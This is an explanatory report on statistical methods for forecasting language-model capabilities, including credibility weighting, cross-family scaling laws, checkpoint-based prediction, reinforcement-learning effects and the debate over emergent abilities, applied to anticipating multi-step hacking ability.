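Bühlmann's formula gives every result from a group equal weight, which makes sense only if the group is not changing. Mahler, in *An Example of Credibility and Shifting Risk Parameters*, tested this with baseball, which has cleaner data than insurance. Each of the two major American leagues had the same eight teams from 1901 to 1960. Mahler used the percentage of games a team lost in a season, and weighted the team's own record against the overall average of 50 percent.

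The correlation between a team's results was about 0.64 for seasons one year apart, 0.29 for seasons five years apart and 0.1 for seasons ten years apart. If teams had stayed equally good, the correlation would have been as high for seasons ten years apart as for consecutive ones. Actuaries call such changes in underlying quality *shifting risk parameters*.

When every season had equal weight, adding older seasons raised the average squared error from 0.0052 with one season to 0.0070 with ten. When Mahler let the weights differ, the error with ten seasons fell to 0.0047. The latest season then had about 56 percent of the weight, and no other season had more than about 11 percent. Even recent data deserved less weight when the prediction was for a more distant season. In one league, the best weight on the latest season fell from 68 percent for predictions one year ahead to 11 percent for ten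 years ahead. Most of the remaining weight went to the average.

An AI forecaster should likewise give less weight to models from several generations ago, and rely less on any one family when predicting several generations ahead. But baseball teams drift up and down around a fixed average, while AI developers keep improving their methods, so an old model's results are too low as well as less relevant. The smallest and oldest models in a family are the least like the target, but they also provide much of the evidence about the slope because they are far from the centre of the data, so giving them less weight makes the slope harder to estimate.

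Evidence about AI seems to go out of date faster for some skills than for others. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of open models with many kinds of post-training. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve to estimate the score that 98 percent of models with a given amount of pre-training compute should fall below. They sorted the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next.

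On four benchmarks covering general knowledge, science and reasoning puzzles, the share of new models below the old boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics problems, the boundary kept moving up, so newer models exceeded the old one more often than expected. The same happened to a lesser extent on a test of following instructions.

The stability on the other four benchmarks is less impressive than it sounds, because only 2 percent of models should exceed the boundary and an error of 2 percentage points can double that share. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute. Most of the periods lasted only three months, and Zhang and colleagues tested each boundary only at amounts of compute found in both periods. Their results therefore support using models a few months old to predict others of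 similar size, but the study did not test extrapolation to larger models.

Over longer periods the changes were much larger. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score that models with 13 billion parameters could reach. Between the start and end of their data, it rose from 3 to 94 percent on the mathematics problems and from 15 to 52 percent on a knowledge test that had looked stable from one period to the next. Some of that rise may come from training models of the same size on more text, which uses more compute. None of the six benchmarks measures a dangerous capability, so a developer would have to measure separately how quickly old hacking results become less useful for prediction. It could do this as Mahler did, by checking how the correlation between a family's results falls as the gap between its models grows.

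### Methods that share information between model families

Machine-learning researchers have developed methods with much the same structure. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, predict a large model's scores from public data on many families and as little as one small model from its own. They assume that a few underlying skills, such as reasoning, determine the scores on all benchmarks, and that each skill θ follows

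θ = α + β₁ ln s + β₂ ln t + β₃ (ln s)(ln t)

where s is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. Each family has its own α for each skill, which represents how efficiently it turns compute into ability, but all families share the same three β values.

In actuarial terms, this gives the family's own level a weight of 1 and its own slope a weight of 0. In the invented example, it would add the full 0.6 logits to the curve and predict 40 percent, which happens to match the credibility forecast. If the developer had tested only the smallest sibling, it would add 0.2 logits and predict 31 percent, because one model can't show whether the family's lead is growing.

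Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on 12 benchmarks and 30 families, hiding all but the smallest model of one family at a time. Its errors on the hidden models were similar to or lower than those of a version that treated every benchmark separately, and it often did better than methods based on total compute alone. On some benchmarks, however, one shared level for all families predicted about as well as separate levels, and for a test of AI agents the researchers had to drop the separate levels to avoid fitting noise. Developers also have few results on most dangerous capability tests, so separate levels may fit noise there too.

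Cai and colleagues use partial pooling for the levels and also calculate prediction intervals, which *Sloth* does not. They tested the intervals by withholding larger models from families including Llama 3 and Qwen 2 and keeping the smaller ones. Nearly all the 95 percent intervals contained the actual score, though they were wide on two benchmarks, which covered graduate-level science and multi-step reasoning. Most of the width came from the scatter of individual scores rather than from errors in estimating the formula. Scatter also accounts for most of the variance in the invented example (0.30 out of 0.517).

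This is good evidence for pooling levels, but prediction is harder for a developer at the frontier. When Cai and colleagues held out Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter model, the data still included models of about that size from other families, so the shared curve did not have to extend beyond the data. A developer predicting a model larger than any existing one would have no data from models of that size.

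Both methods also assume that all families gain equally from more parameters and more text. Ruan and colleagues found that some families gained much more from compute than others, although some of that difference may come from how developers divided compute between parameters and text, which the newer methods handle separately. Cai and colleagues leave it to future work to let slopes vary between families. The actuaries' approach already lets slopes vary, but this helps little with three siblings.

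In *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025) share information between whole learning curves, which show how a model's loss falls during training. They trained 30 small language models with different widths and numbers of layers, then hid the curves of the larger ones. They predicted the hidden curves with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a curve and its uncertainty from related curves. In the test with the least training data, the average error in loss was 0.12, compared with 0.20 for the next best method.

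They then used the predicted curves to estimate a scaling law. With all 30 real curves, the slope on a logarithmic scale was −0.056.

| Compute spent on the visible curves, as a share of the total | Estimated slope | Spread over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | −0.043 | ±0.002 |
| 34% | −0.052 | ±0.005 |
| 85% | −0.059 | ±0.006 |

The estimate that used the least compute had the smallest spread, ±0.002, but the largest error, missing the true slope by more than six times that spread. Repeating a calculation on the same few models shows how stable the method is, but it can't reveal an error that those models share. A developer that took ±0.002 as the full uncertainty would be very confident in a slope about a quarter too shallow.

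### Assumptions behind the weights

The weights depend on the assumption that families are *exchangeable*, meaning that, before seeing any results, the developer has no reason to expect the target's family to differ from the others in a particular direction. A developer that has added a large collection of hacking exercises to the target family's training data has such a reason. Pulling that family's forecast towards the average would make it too low.

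The example also assumes that progress in logits stays linear up to 10^26 operations. Some researchers report abilities that break this pattern by appearing suddenly. The way people measure a trend can also distort it. In another of Ranney's examples, an insurer counts no more than $100,000 of each claim. As costs rise, more claims reach the cap, so measured growth of 4 percent a year corresponds to actual growth of about 5.55 percent. A fixed token limit could similarly flatten a model family's slope, since AISI found that newer models gain more from larger token budgets.

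Even a curve with the right shape has some error at 10^26 operations. If that error had a standard deviation of 0.5 logits and were independent of the other errors, the total variance would rise from 0.517 to 0.767, and the interval would widen from 17–69 percent to about 14–74 percent.

The variances come from smaller models and may not hold at larger scale. The slope variance of 0.05 matters most, and a developer with data on only a few families can't estimate it well. If the true variance were 0.20, the weight on the family's slope would be 0.57, the forecast would be 46 percent and the interval would run from about 18 to 78 percent. The three siblings' results are compatible with a slope variance of 0.05 or 0.20.

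Better estimates of these variances would not help with a change that no comparison model has undergone. Suppose the developer uses a new kind of post-training on the target that adds δ logits to its score. Every forecast based on models without it is too low by δ. If the weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, and add up to 1, the error of the combined forecast is

−(w₁δ + w₂δ + …) = −δ

The weights cancel out of the error, so shifting weight from the siblings to outside models, or from old models to recent ones, doesn't change it. In the example, if δ is 1.5 logits, the expected result is 1.1 logits, or a 75 percent success rate, which is above the 90 percent interval. Testing more siblings without the new post-training would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

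Applying the new post-training to some of the siblings would give an estimate of δ, but the estimate would be too low if the effect grows with scale. Without such trials, forecasters would see the change only in later results. Zhang and colleagues note that a new type of training could raise their boundary, and that forecasters would notice when too many models in the next period exceeded the old boundary. Developers would already have trained those models by then.

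## Are earlier checkpoints better evidence than smaller finished models?

A developer can look for such a change before training ends by testing checkpoints of the target model. These checkpoints share the target's size, design, data and random seed, the number that sets the model's starting parameters and usually the order of its training text, but a forecaster who relies on them has to predict the effect of the remaining training. Smaller finished models have completed the whole process, including the post-training that often adds the skills a developer worries about, so the forecaster has to predict the effect of size instead.

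### Forecasting the final loss

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, tested both approaches on the training records of 485 language models. They modelled loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens so far, and the other letters are constants for each family. N stays the same during a training run, so a forecaster using the target's own checkpoints only has to extend the curve in D. Even so, a reliable forecast needed up to 30 percent of the full run. By then the developer of a leading model may have spent tens of millions of dollars.

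Smaller models cost much less to train, and their intermediate checkpoints are useful too. Fits that included checkpoints from throughout the smaller models' runs predicted the largest model's loss better than fits to the final checkpoints alone. The earliest checkpoints sometimes made predictions worse, because loss is erratic at the start of training. In two open model families, OPT and Pythia, excluding checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens reduced the error from above 15 percent to between 4 and 10 percent. Forecasters can rarely expect an error below 4 percent, because two runs that differ only in their random seed can end with losses that differ by nearly that much.

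The method that needs the least compute borrows the constants for size, A and α, from another family and fits the rest to checkpoints of a single model. In the OLMo family, this predicted a model with 7 billion parameters from one with 1 billion to within 1 percent. In the OPT family, predictions for the model with 175 billion parameters were wrong by 37 percent when they came from the 8.7-billion model, 25 percent from the 13-billion model and 15 percent from the 30-billion model. Assuming that each family's largest model would be no better than its best smaller one gave an average error of 18 percent across all the families, so borrowing constants can be less accurate than fitting no curve.

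### Why an unfinished model scores too low

Developers usually lower the learning rate to near zero over the course of pre-training. A checkpoint from the middle of the run still has a high learning rate, so its parameters have not settled. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this by comparing a model trained on a complete 40-billion-token run with a checkpoint taken 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run. They gave both the same short fine-tuning, then tested them on easy mathematics problems.

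| Model after 40 billion tokens | Multiple-choice tests, before fine-tuning | Easy mathematics, one attempt | Easy mathematics, at least one success in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished run | 49.4% | 3.0% | 18.0% |
| Checkpoint of a longer run | 49.1% | 1.4% | 9.4% |

The multiple-choice scores were almost equal, but the checkpoint solved only about half as many mathematics problems. A developer that compared the checkpoint directly with finished models would underestimate it.

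*DataDecide* (2025) seems to contradict this, since it found that checkpoints were as good as finished models of equal compute for deciding which training data are best. But a high learning rate doesn't change a ranking if it lowers every score by a similar amount. *DataDecide* also used multiple-choice tests, and in *EvoLM* the learning rate barely affected scores on such tests.

Developers can correct for much of this problem by copying a checkpoint and training the copy briefly while lowering its learning rate to near zero. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, did this at 14 points in a 200-billion-token run, using 5 billion tokens each time.

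### From early checkpoints to final accuracy

Patel and colleagues looked for a signal that appears before a checkpoint can pass a test. They gave each checkpoint a worked solution written by a stronger model and measured how well the checkpoint predicted each next token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still follow the solution. They combined ten measures, such as whether the next token was among the model's five likeliest guesses, with eight ways of weighting the tokens to produce 80 *proxy metrics*. For each benchmark, they chose the metric that extrapolated best within the early checkpoints.

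They then fitted accuracy to the chosen metric using checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of OLMo-3-7B's training and predicted the model's accuracy at 1.4 million steps.

| Prediction based on | Average error, ten benchmarks | Error on HellaSwag (common sense) | Error on ARC Easy (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy metric | 2.4 points | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| Loss on general text | 5.9 points | 9.4 | 0.1 |
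| Compute | 5.5 points | 10.5 | 3.6 |

The proxy metrics predicted better than loss on seven of the ten benchmarks. Each error is measured against a single final score, so the smallest errors are probably partly due to luck.

The 80,000 steps are less than 6 percent of the run, far below the 30 percent that Choshen and colleagues sometimes needed. But all ten results come from one training run, and all ten benchmarks are multiple-choice. Patel and colleagues did not use this method to predict accuracy on hard reasoning problems or agent tasks, which resemble hacking more than multiple-choice questions do.

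### Forecasting when an ability will appear

Checkpoints can also help predict when a model will acquire a particular ability. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied *induction*, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding what came next the last time it appeared. Before models learn induction, they develop an internal component that attends to the token just before the current one. Howe used this component as an early sign of induction.

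Howe trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their random seeds. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor passed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, and the models reached that threshold in almost exactly the order in which they learned induction. A rule based on loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

Howe used 15 of the runs to set a 300-step interval that should contain the true step 90 percent of the time. The interval contained the true step in all 15 other runs. Howe then published the rule before training any new models. The rule was correct for all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the data, and for 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language.

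The 975-step delay depended on the training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate, the delay became 2.27 times as long. A ratio worked better than a fixed delay. Induction appeared at about 1.19 times the precursor's step, with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36. If the precursor appears at step 5,000, the forecast is step 5,950, with an interval from 5,550 to 6,800. In a third blind test, at a new learning rate, induction appeared within the predicted interval in all five runs, though five successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55 percent.

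False alarms were a bigger problem. Howe trained some models that could not learn induction, for example because their data contained no repetition. The precursor never appeared in these models in the original language, but it appeared in all 10 of them in another language, where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons. Howe removed the false alarms by also requiring an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour. A precursor of hacking could also cause false alarms, since skills such as reading code are useful for many other things.

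Howe lists use on frontier models as "not established". Most of the worrying capabilities have no known precursor, and a developer has only one run of its largest model and no blocked runs for measuring false alarms.

Smaller models may be enough to predict when some abilities appear. Howe found that Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters all learned induction after about 2.1 billion training tokens, although the public checkpoints are too far apart to reveal small differences.

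### Using finished runs to read an unfinished one

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested forecasts on 682 real training runs. Forecasters saw the first 20 percent of each run, and language models also saw its settings and code. A score of 0 means a forecast was no better than repeating the last observed value, and 1 means it was perfect. On loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program scored 0.62. On reward curves from reinforcement learning, they scored only 0.43 and 0.13. Reinforcement learning, the stage that may add the most worrying capabilities, was therefore much harder to predict from its early steps. No method reliably identified runs that would later fail.

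Finished runs improved these forecasts. When Zhao and colleagues showed one language model the complete curves of three similar runs, its error on loss curves fell by 39 percent. The gain depended on having a close match. When there were few past runs to choose from, the error fell by only about 10 percent, which could have been chance.

Checkpoints also contain no evidence about changes that a developer makes later in training. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues froze part of some models after the observed 20 percent of training. The model that was ahead at that point finished ahead in only 46 percent of pairs. Two language models that read a description of the change picked the eventual winner in all 36 pairs. A developer forecasting from checkpoints should therefore list any planned changes, such as a new mix of data near the end, and look for finished models whose training included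 them.

### Hundreds of checkpoints from one run

A single training run can supply hundreds of checkpoints, but they share a seed, a data order and every other chance event in that run. If the errors of any two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9, then 100 checkpoints count as about 1.1 independent cases after adjusting for clustering.

An unlucky random seed that makes a model slightly worse than expected matters less when the checkpoints come from the target itself. The finished target will probably be worse too, so the forecast should include that effect. When the checkpoints come from a smaller model, the effect does not carry over to the target, and all of it becomes forecast error. Choshen and colleagues therefore suggest fitting a curve to at least five models, preferably of different sizes.

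Averaging neighbouring checkpoints removes some of the random variation between them. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), this improved scaling predictions on 20 of 30 tasks. Averaging can't remove an error that lasts for the whole run. A forecaster who treats the checkpoints as independent will also get an interval that is too narrow.

Related runs can also make a forecasting method look better than it is. Zhao and colleagues trained one prediction program on past runs, and its skill fell from 0.79 to 0.28 when they withheld runs from the same set of experiments as the run it had to predict. A developer that tests its method on checkpoints from runs it has already used should expect worse results on a new family.

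### What reinforcement learning changes

Pre-training checkpoints can accurately predict a model's performance at the end of pre-training and still be a poor guide to the finished model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that post-training raised the mathematics score of SmolLM3, a small open model, from 58.4 to 82.8 percent. Even a perfect forecast of the earlier score would have been about 24 points too low for the finished model.

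Reinforcement learning can also change which model scores higher. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) compared two 14-billion-parameter models. One scored 23.0 percent before reinforcement learning and 51.0 percent after, while the other rose from 12.8 to 54.2 percent.

Predicting which problems a model will learn to solve is particularly hard. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined 18 post-training runs on two small base models, using mathematics problems that the base models rarely solved. Runs on the same base model tended to improve performance on the same problems. Yet measurements taken before post-training, such as the base model's success rate, explained only 30 percent of the predictable variation in gains for one base model and 24 percent for the other. A model that another group had already post-trained from the same base predicted the gains better. Gains for the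 two base models correlated at only 0.25, so a post-trained model from a different base may not help much.

Shen and colleagues found a much closer relation in overall scores. They trained small language models on chess games, then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. Models with a lower pre-training loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value. Checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model followed a similar pattern.

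The two results are compatible because an overall score can be predictable even when results on individual problems are not. A developer that applies its planned reinforcement learning to several checkpoints can learn how loss relates to the final score. But a dangerous capability may depend on a few hard steps, and Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning sometimes made correct moves on hard puzzles likely, even though the model had previously given them less than a 5 percent chance. A near-zero success rate at a checkpoint therefore does not rule out success later.

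Reinforcement learning on a very early checkpoint can also give misleading results. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) used it to raise a model's score on school mathematics from about 2 to 18 percent after only 4 billion tokens of pre-training. But on some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, the same method failed with some random seeds. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports a similar failure in models learning to multiply when reinforcement learning began too early. A failed trial on an early checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the finished model will lack the ability.

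### When to prefer each kind of evidence

A developer can combine the two by taking the target model's score before reinforcement learning and adding the gain that a smaller model got from it. *EvoLM* provides data to test this method. Reinforcement learning raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on mathematics problems from 14.2 to 22.5 percent, when testers took the most common of 16 answers. A 4-billion-parameter model with the same amount of pre-training scored 26.4 percent before reinforcement learning. Adding the smaller model's gain of 8.3 points gives a prediction of 34.7 percent, and the larger model's actual score after reinforcement learning was 34.8 percent.

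The same calculation was off by at most 1.1 points on two other mathematics measures and at most 2.7 points on reasoning outside mathematics. These results come from only one pair of models, which are fairly close in size. The method probably also requires similar training data, since Bansal and colleagues got much larger gains from reinforcement learning after adding mathematical text to pre-training, but not after making the model four times as large.

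Before training starts, the target model has no checkpoints, so smaller finished models are the best evidence from its family. A developer that has to decide on security before training cannot wait for better evidence. The smaller models are most useful if there are at least five of them, they have had the planned post-training, and they score measurably above chance on the relevant test.

After about a third of pre-training, the target model's own checkpoints usually predict its final loss and ordinary benchmark scores better than smaller finished models do. Their advantage is greatest when the target is much larger than any finished model in its family, because forecasting from checkpoints doesn't require extrapolating across size. The developer should lower the learning rate on a copy of each checkpoint before comparing it with finished models.

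For a skill that depends heavily on post-training, such as hacking over many steps, a smaller finished model is usually better evidence than a pre-training checkpoint. If all the smaller models fail the test, the developer can learn more by applying the planned post-training to a late checkpoint of the target. Checkpoints from the target's actual post-training are closer to the finished model, but testing them can miss a late improvement, such as Mythos Preview's on the "Cooling Tower" range.

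## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Some abilities, like finishing the "Cooling Tower" range, are missing from every comparison model and then appear in a new one. Researchers call an ability *emergent* if it appears this way as models grow. Since 2022 they have argued about whether such abilities appear suddenly or only seem to because of how people score them.

### Flat scores and sudden rises

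*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that loss on general text fell steadily with scale, while scores on some tasks stayed flat over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model managed 8 percent, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80 percent. In a family of Google models that wrote programs, the success rate barely changed over two orders of magnitude in size, then rose from 6 to 13 percent when the size doubled.

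They compared predicting performance on one task to forecasting one day's weather, which is harder than forecasting a seasonal average. Loss averages over so much that one task barely affects it, so performance on that task can change quickly while loss changes slowly. Their examples were harmless, but they warned that harmful abilities might also appear in large models with no trace in smaller ones.

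A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the definition that most of the debate uses. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, performance stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it. They collected dozens of examples, including these:

| Ability | Model family | Training compute at which it appeared |
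|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Solving more word problems by reasoning step by step | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The scale at which an ability appears can differ between model families. On one arithmetic benchmark, Google's LaMDA family needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 before its scores rose.

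A flat trend can mislead even when there is a plausible explanation for it. On the test of word meanings, GPT-3's largest model did no better than chance when it was given one example, and its developers suggested that the design or the training objective might be to blame. Google then trained PaLM with about eight times the compute and without the suggested changes, and it scored above chance, which showed that more scale was enough.

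Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody can predict an emergent ability by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. This is true of scores that stayed at chance, because they show no trend to extrapolate, but it doesn't follow for other measurements of the same models. On six of the tasks, Wei and colleagues found that loss improved even in small models that still scored at chance. But they couldn't predict from this improvement at what scale the scores would start to rise.

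### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that a model family's loss on the correct answers falls smoothly as its models grow. The probability p of producing any one correct token is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too. But if an answer has n tokens and the test gives a point only when all of them are right, a model whose errors are independent earns the point with probability

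P = p^n

When an answer has many tokens, a model's chance of getting them all right stays near zero until its chance of getting each one right is quite close to 1, and then climbs fast. If testers counted wrong tokens instead of grading whole answers, they would see steady progress in the same answers.

The same arithmetic applies to a task with ten independent steps:

| Success per step | Average share of steps correct | Success on the whole task | Logit of whole-task success |
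|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% | −6.9 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 11% | −2.1 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 60% | 0.4 |

A small test makes the jump look even sharper. If a model succeeds 0.1 percent of the time and testers give it 100 tasks, it will score zero about nine times out of ten, and the testers may conclude that it can't do such tasks at all.

The last column shows a problem for any forecast that assumes steady progress in logits, including the one in the example with three siblings. A straight line through the first two whole-task logits would predict 96 percent success at the third point, but the true figure is 60 percent. The whole-task logit rises about five times as fast as the per-step logit when per-step success is 0.5, but only 1.25 times as fast when it is 0.95. A line fitted to very low scores on a long task will therefore tend to overshoot.

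Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. As the models grew, their scores jumped when only a fully correct answer counted, but improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by the number of tokens that needed correcting. The researchers also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

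Ganguli's figures for three-digit addition allow a rough check of how much of the sudden rise is due to scoring only whole answers. If errors in the three digits were independent, whole-answer scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent would mean per-digit accuracy of about 22, 43 and 93 percent. Per-digit accuracy rises less sharply, but it still more than doubles between the last two models. Those two models also differed 13-fold in size, and with no results in between, a smooth rise can look like a jump.

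Schaeffer and colleagues then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had identified in it appeared under one of two scores. One gave credit only for an exact match with the correct answer, and the other only when the model's preferred choice was correct. This would be weaker evidence if testers used those two scores for most tasks anyway. More convincingly, the researchers created emergence on purpose by taking image classifiers that improved steadily with size and giving them credit only for getting several images in a row right. Measured this way, performance jumped as the classifiers grew.

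"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" claims that some reported emergent abilities were mirages, not that emergent abilities never occur. It also acknowledges that errors are not independent, which changes the arithmetic. Suppose that success per step averages 0.8, but half the tasks are easy (0.95 per step) and half are hard (0.65). A model would then complete 31 percent of the ten-step tasks, almost three times the 11 percent in the table. Real scores on long tasks can therefore start rising earlier, and rise less steeply, than p^n implies.

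### When only the whole task counts

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) respond to the mirage argument by noting that in many settings that matter for policy, the score of interest may itself be all-or-nothing. For example, an attacker who completes eight steps out of ten may get nothing. The rise from 11 to 60 percent is just as real for the victim if researchers switch to a smoother score.

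The smoother score can still make that rise easier to forecast. A developer can predict success per step and then convert it to success on the whole task, though the conversion magnifies errors. If the developer predicts 90 percent success per step, give or take 3 percentage points, the forecast for a ten-step task is 35 percent, with a range from 25 to 48 percent.

This conversion is more complicated for agents. In NIST's test on the 32-step range "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished one attempt in ten. A model with a constant 95.8 percent chance of passing each step would also average 17 steps and would finish about 25 percent of its attempts, which is compatible with one success in ten. To average 28.5 steps, as the strongest US models did, a model would need a 99.3 percent chance per step and would finish about 80 percent of its attempts. If the chance is the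 same at every step, raising it by 3.5 percentage points therefore more than triples the completion rate.

But some steps of an attack are harder than others. Suppose no current model can complete step 18. Models that can complete the first 17 steps will all stop there, and their average progress will look flat however much they improve at the other steps. The first model to solve step 18 may complete the rest of the attack, in which case even a partial-credit score would jump. Developers can look for such bottlenecks by starting the model partway through the attack and testing the steps separately.

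Retries have the opposite effect. If an agent can notice a failure and try each step up to three times, a success rate of 0.5 per try becomes 0.875 per step, and it completes 26 percent of ten-step tasks instead of 0.1 percent. At 0.8 per try, it completes 92 percent. These figures assume that tries are independent and that failures do no lasting damage, such as setting off an alarm. Even so, a modest improvement in noticing mistakes could raise completion rates more than a large improvement in getting each step right the first time, and a forecaster who extrapolated only first-try success would miss this effect.

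There is much less evidence on emergence in agents and reinforcement learning than in pre-training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent survey, still relies on the results from 2022 and 2023 when it discusses emergence. Reinforcement learning could even turn an apparent jump caused by scoring into a real jump in ability. If a model is rewarded only for finishing a task and finishes one attempt in a thousand, it gets almost no signal to learn from. Once it finishes one in nine, it gets plenty and may then improve quickly. This conjecture would fit the finding that reward curves are harder to predict than loss curves.

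### Thresholds that smoother scores did not remove

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that some jumps remain even under a continuous score, so the mirage argument does not explain every case. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then compared each model's loss with its results on 12 benchmarks.

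On eight benchmarks, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematics word problems, each in English and Chinese, all the models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. This threshold was about the same for models of every size that reached it. On the two sets of exam questions, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer instead of the share of questions answered correctly. Snell and colleagues also found that the jump remained on MMLU and a test of common sense when they used a probability-based score.

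Du's group also explain why the Brier score, a popular smooth measure, can mislead. On a multiple-choice question, it adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. With four options, a model with no skill does best by giving each option 25 percent, which scores 0.75. If it instead gives 70 percent to one option at random and 10 percent to each of the others, it scores 1.02 on average. A larger model that is merely less overconfident can therefore improve smoothly from 1.02 to 0.75 without getting better at identifying the right answer. Smooth improvement is evidence of skill only below 0.75. Schaeffer's group used this score to argue that emergence in LaMDA disappears, so that part of their case is weaker than it looks.

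Du and colleagues found, however, that scores climbed gradually once loss fell below the threshold, rather than jumping. They tried continuous scores only on the exam questions. The mathematics problems gave credit only for a correct final answer, so p^n could explain why those scores stayed low for so long.

Loss is easy to predict from compute, so a developer that knows the loss threshold for an ability can estimate which model will cross it. But nobody knows where the threshold is until a model has been seen to cross it. Its value also depends on the training text and how the developer divides that text into tokens, so a threshold of 2.2 can't be applied to a family trained on other data. If all the comparison models have losses above an unknown threshold, their results on the task contain almost no information about the target model.

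### The same model, trained twice

Most scaling studies train one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds, changing only the random seed. In one experiment, they trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums fairly well and one that could hardly do them at all, with few models in between.

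Differences between training runs can make a smooth change look sudden. The share of successful runs rose gradually as models grew, but the typical result switched from failure to success once successes outnumbered failures. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a jump or a steady rise, depending on the random seeds.

The split did not come from all-or-nothing scoring, because the two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used the loss on each answer's worst token, which changes continuously. They found a similar pattern in larger models. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, reset parts of its final layers and retrained 80 copies on a mixture of news and MMLU questions.

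| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Result on MMLU across the copies |
|---|---|
| 5% | Nearly all close to 0% |
| 10% | Two groups, one near 0% and one at 25% or higher |
| More than 20% | All around 25% or higher |

Random guessing on MMLU gives 25 percent, so a score near zero means the model failed to answer in the required format. Part of the apparent emergence on MMLU may be models learning to reply with a valid choice. This could also explain some of the threshold that Du's group found on exam questions, but not the one on mathematics problems, which are not multiple choice.

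The experiments also showed one real discontinuity, at a minimum number of layers. Single-layer models never learned to count beyond the lengths in their training data, however wide they were, and in the addition experiment successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. More seeds would not have helped models with fewer layers than the minimum. Over a wide range of sizes above it, success was possible but not yet likely, so a single failed run is weak evidence that a size is too small.

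Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause of emergent capabilities. They studied Pythia models at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, all ten models succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average. In each successful run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next.

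The jump coincided with a change in the models' attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to use. To test whether this change caused the improvement, the researchers took a checkpoint from just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns of some components with those from just after the jump. Changing up to 16 components recovered most of the improvement, so the models had already learned nearly everything else the task needed.

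*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output, such as word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. A scoring rule could not easily have produced that. All these models are tiny by current standards, and a dangerous capability probably combines many skills that a model learns at different times. The individual jumps could average out into a fairly smooth curve, or one late skill could delay the whole capability.

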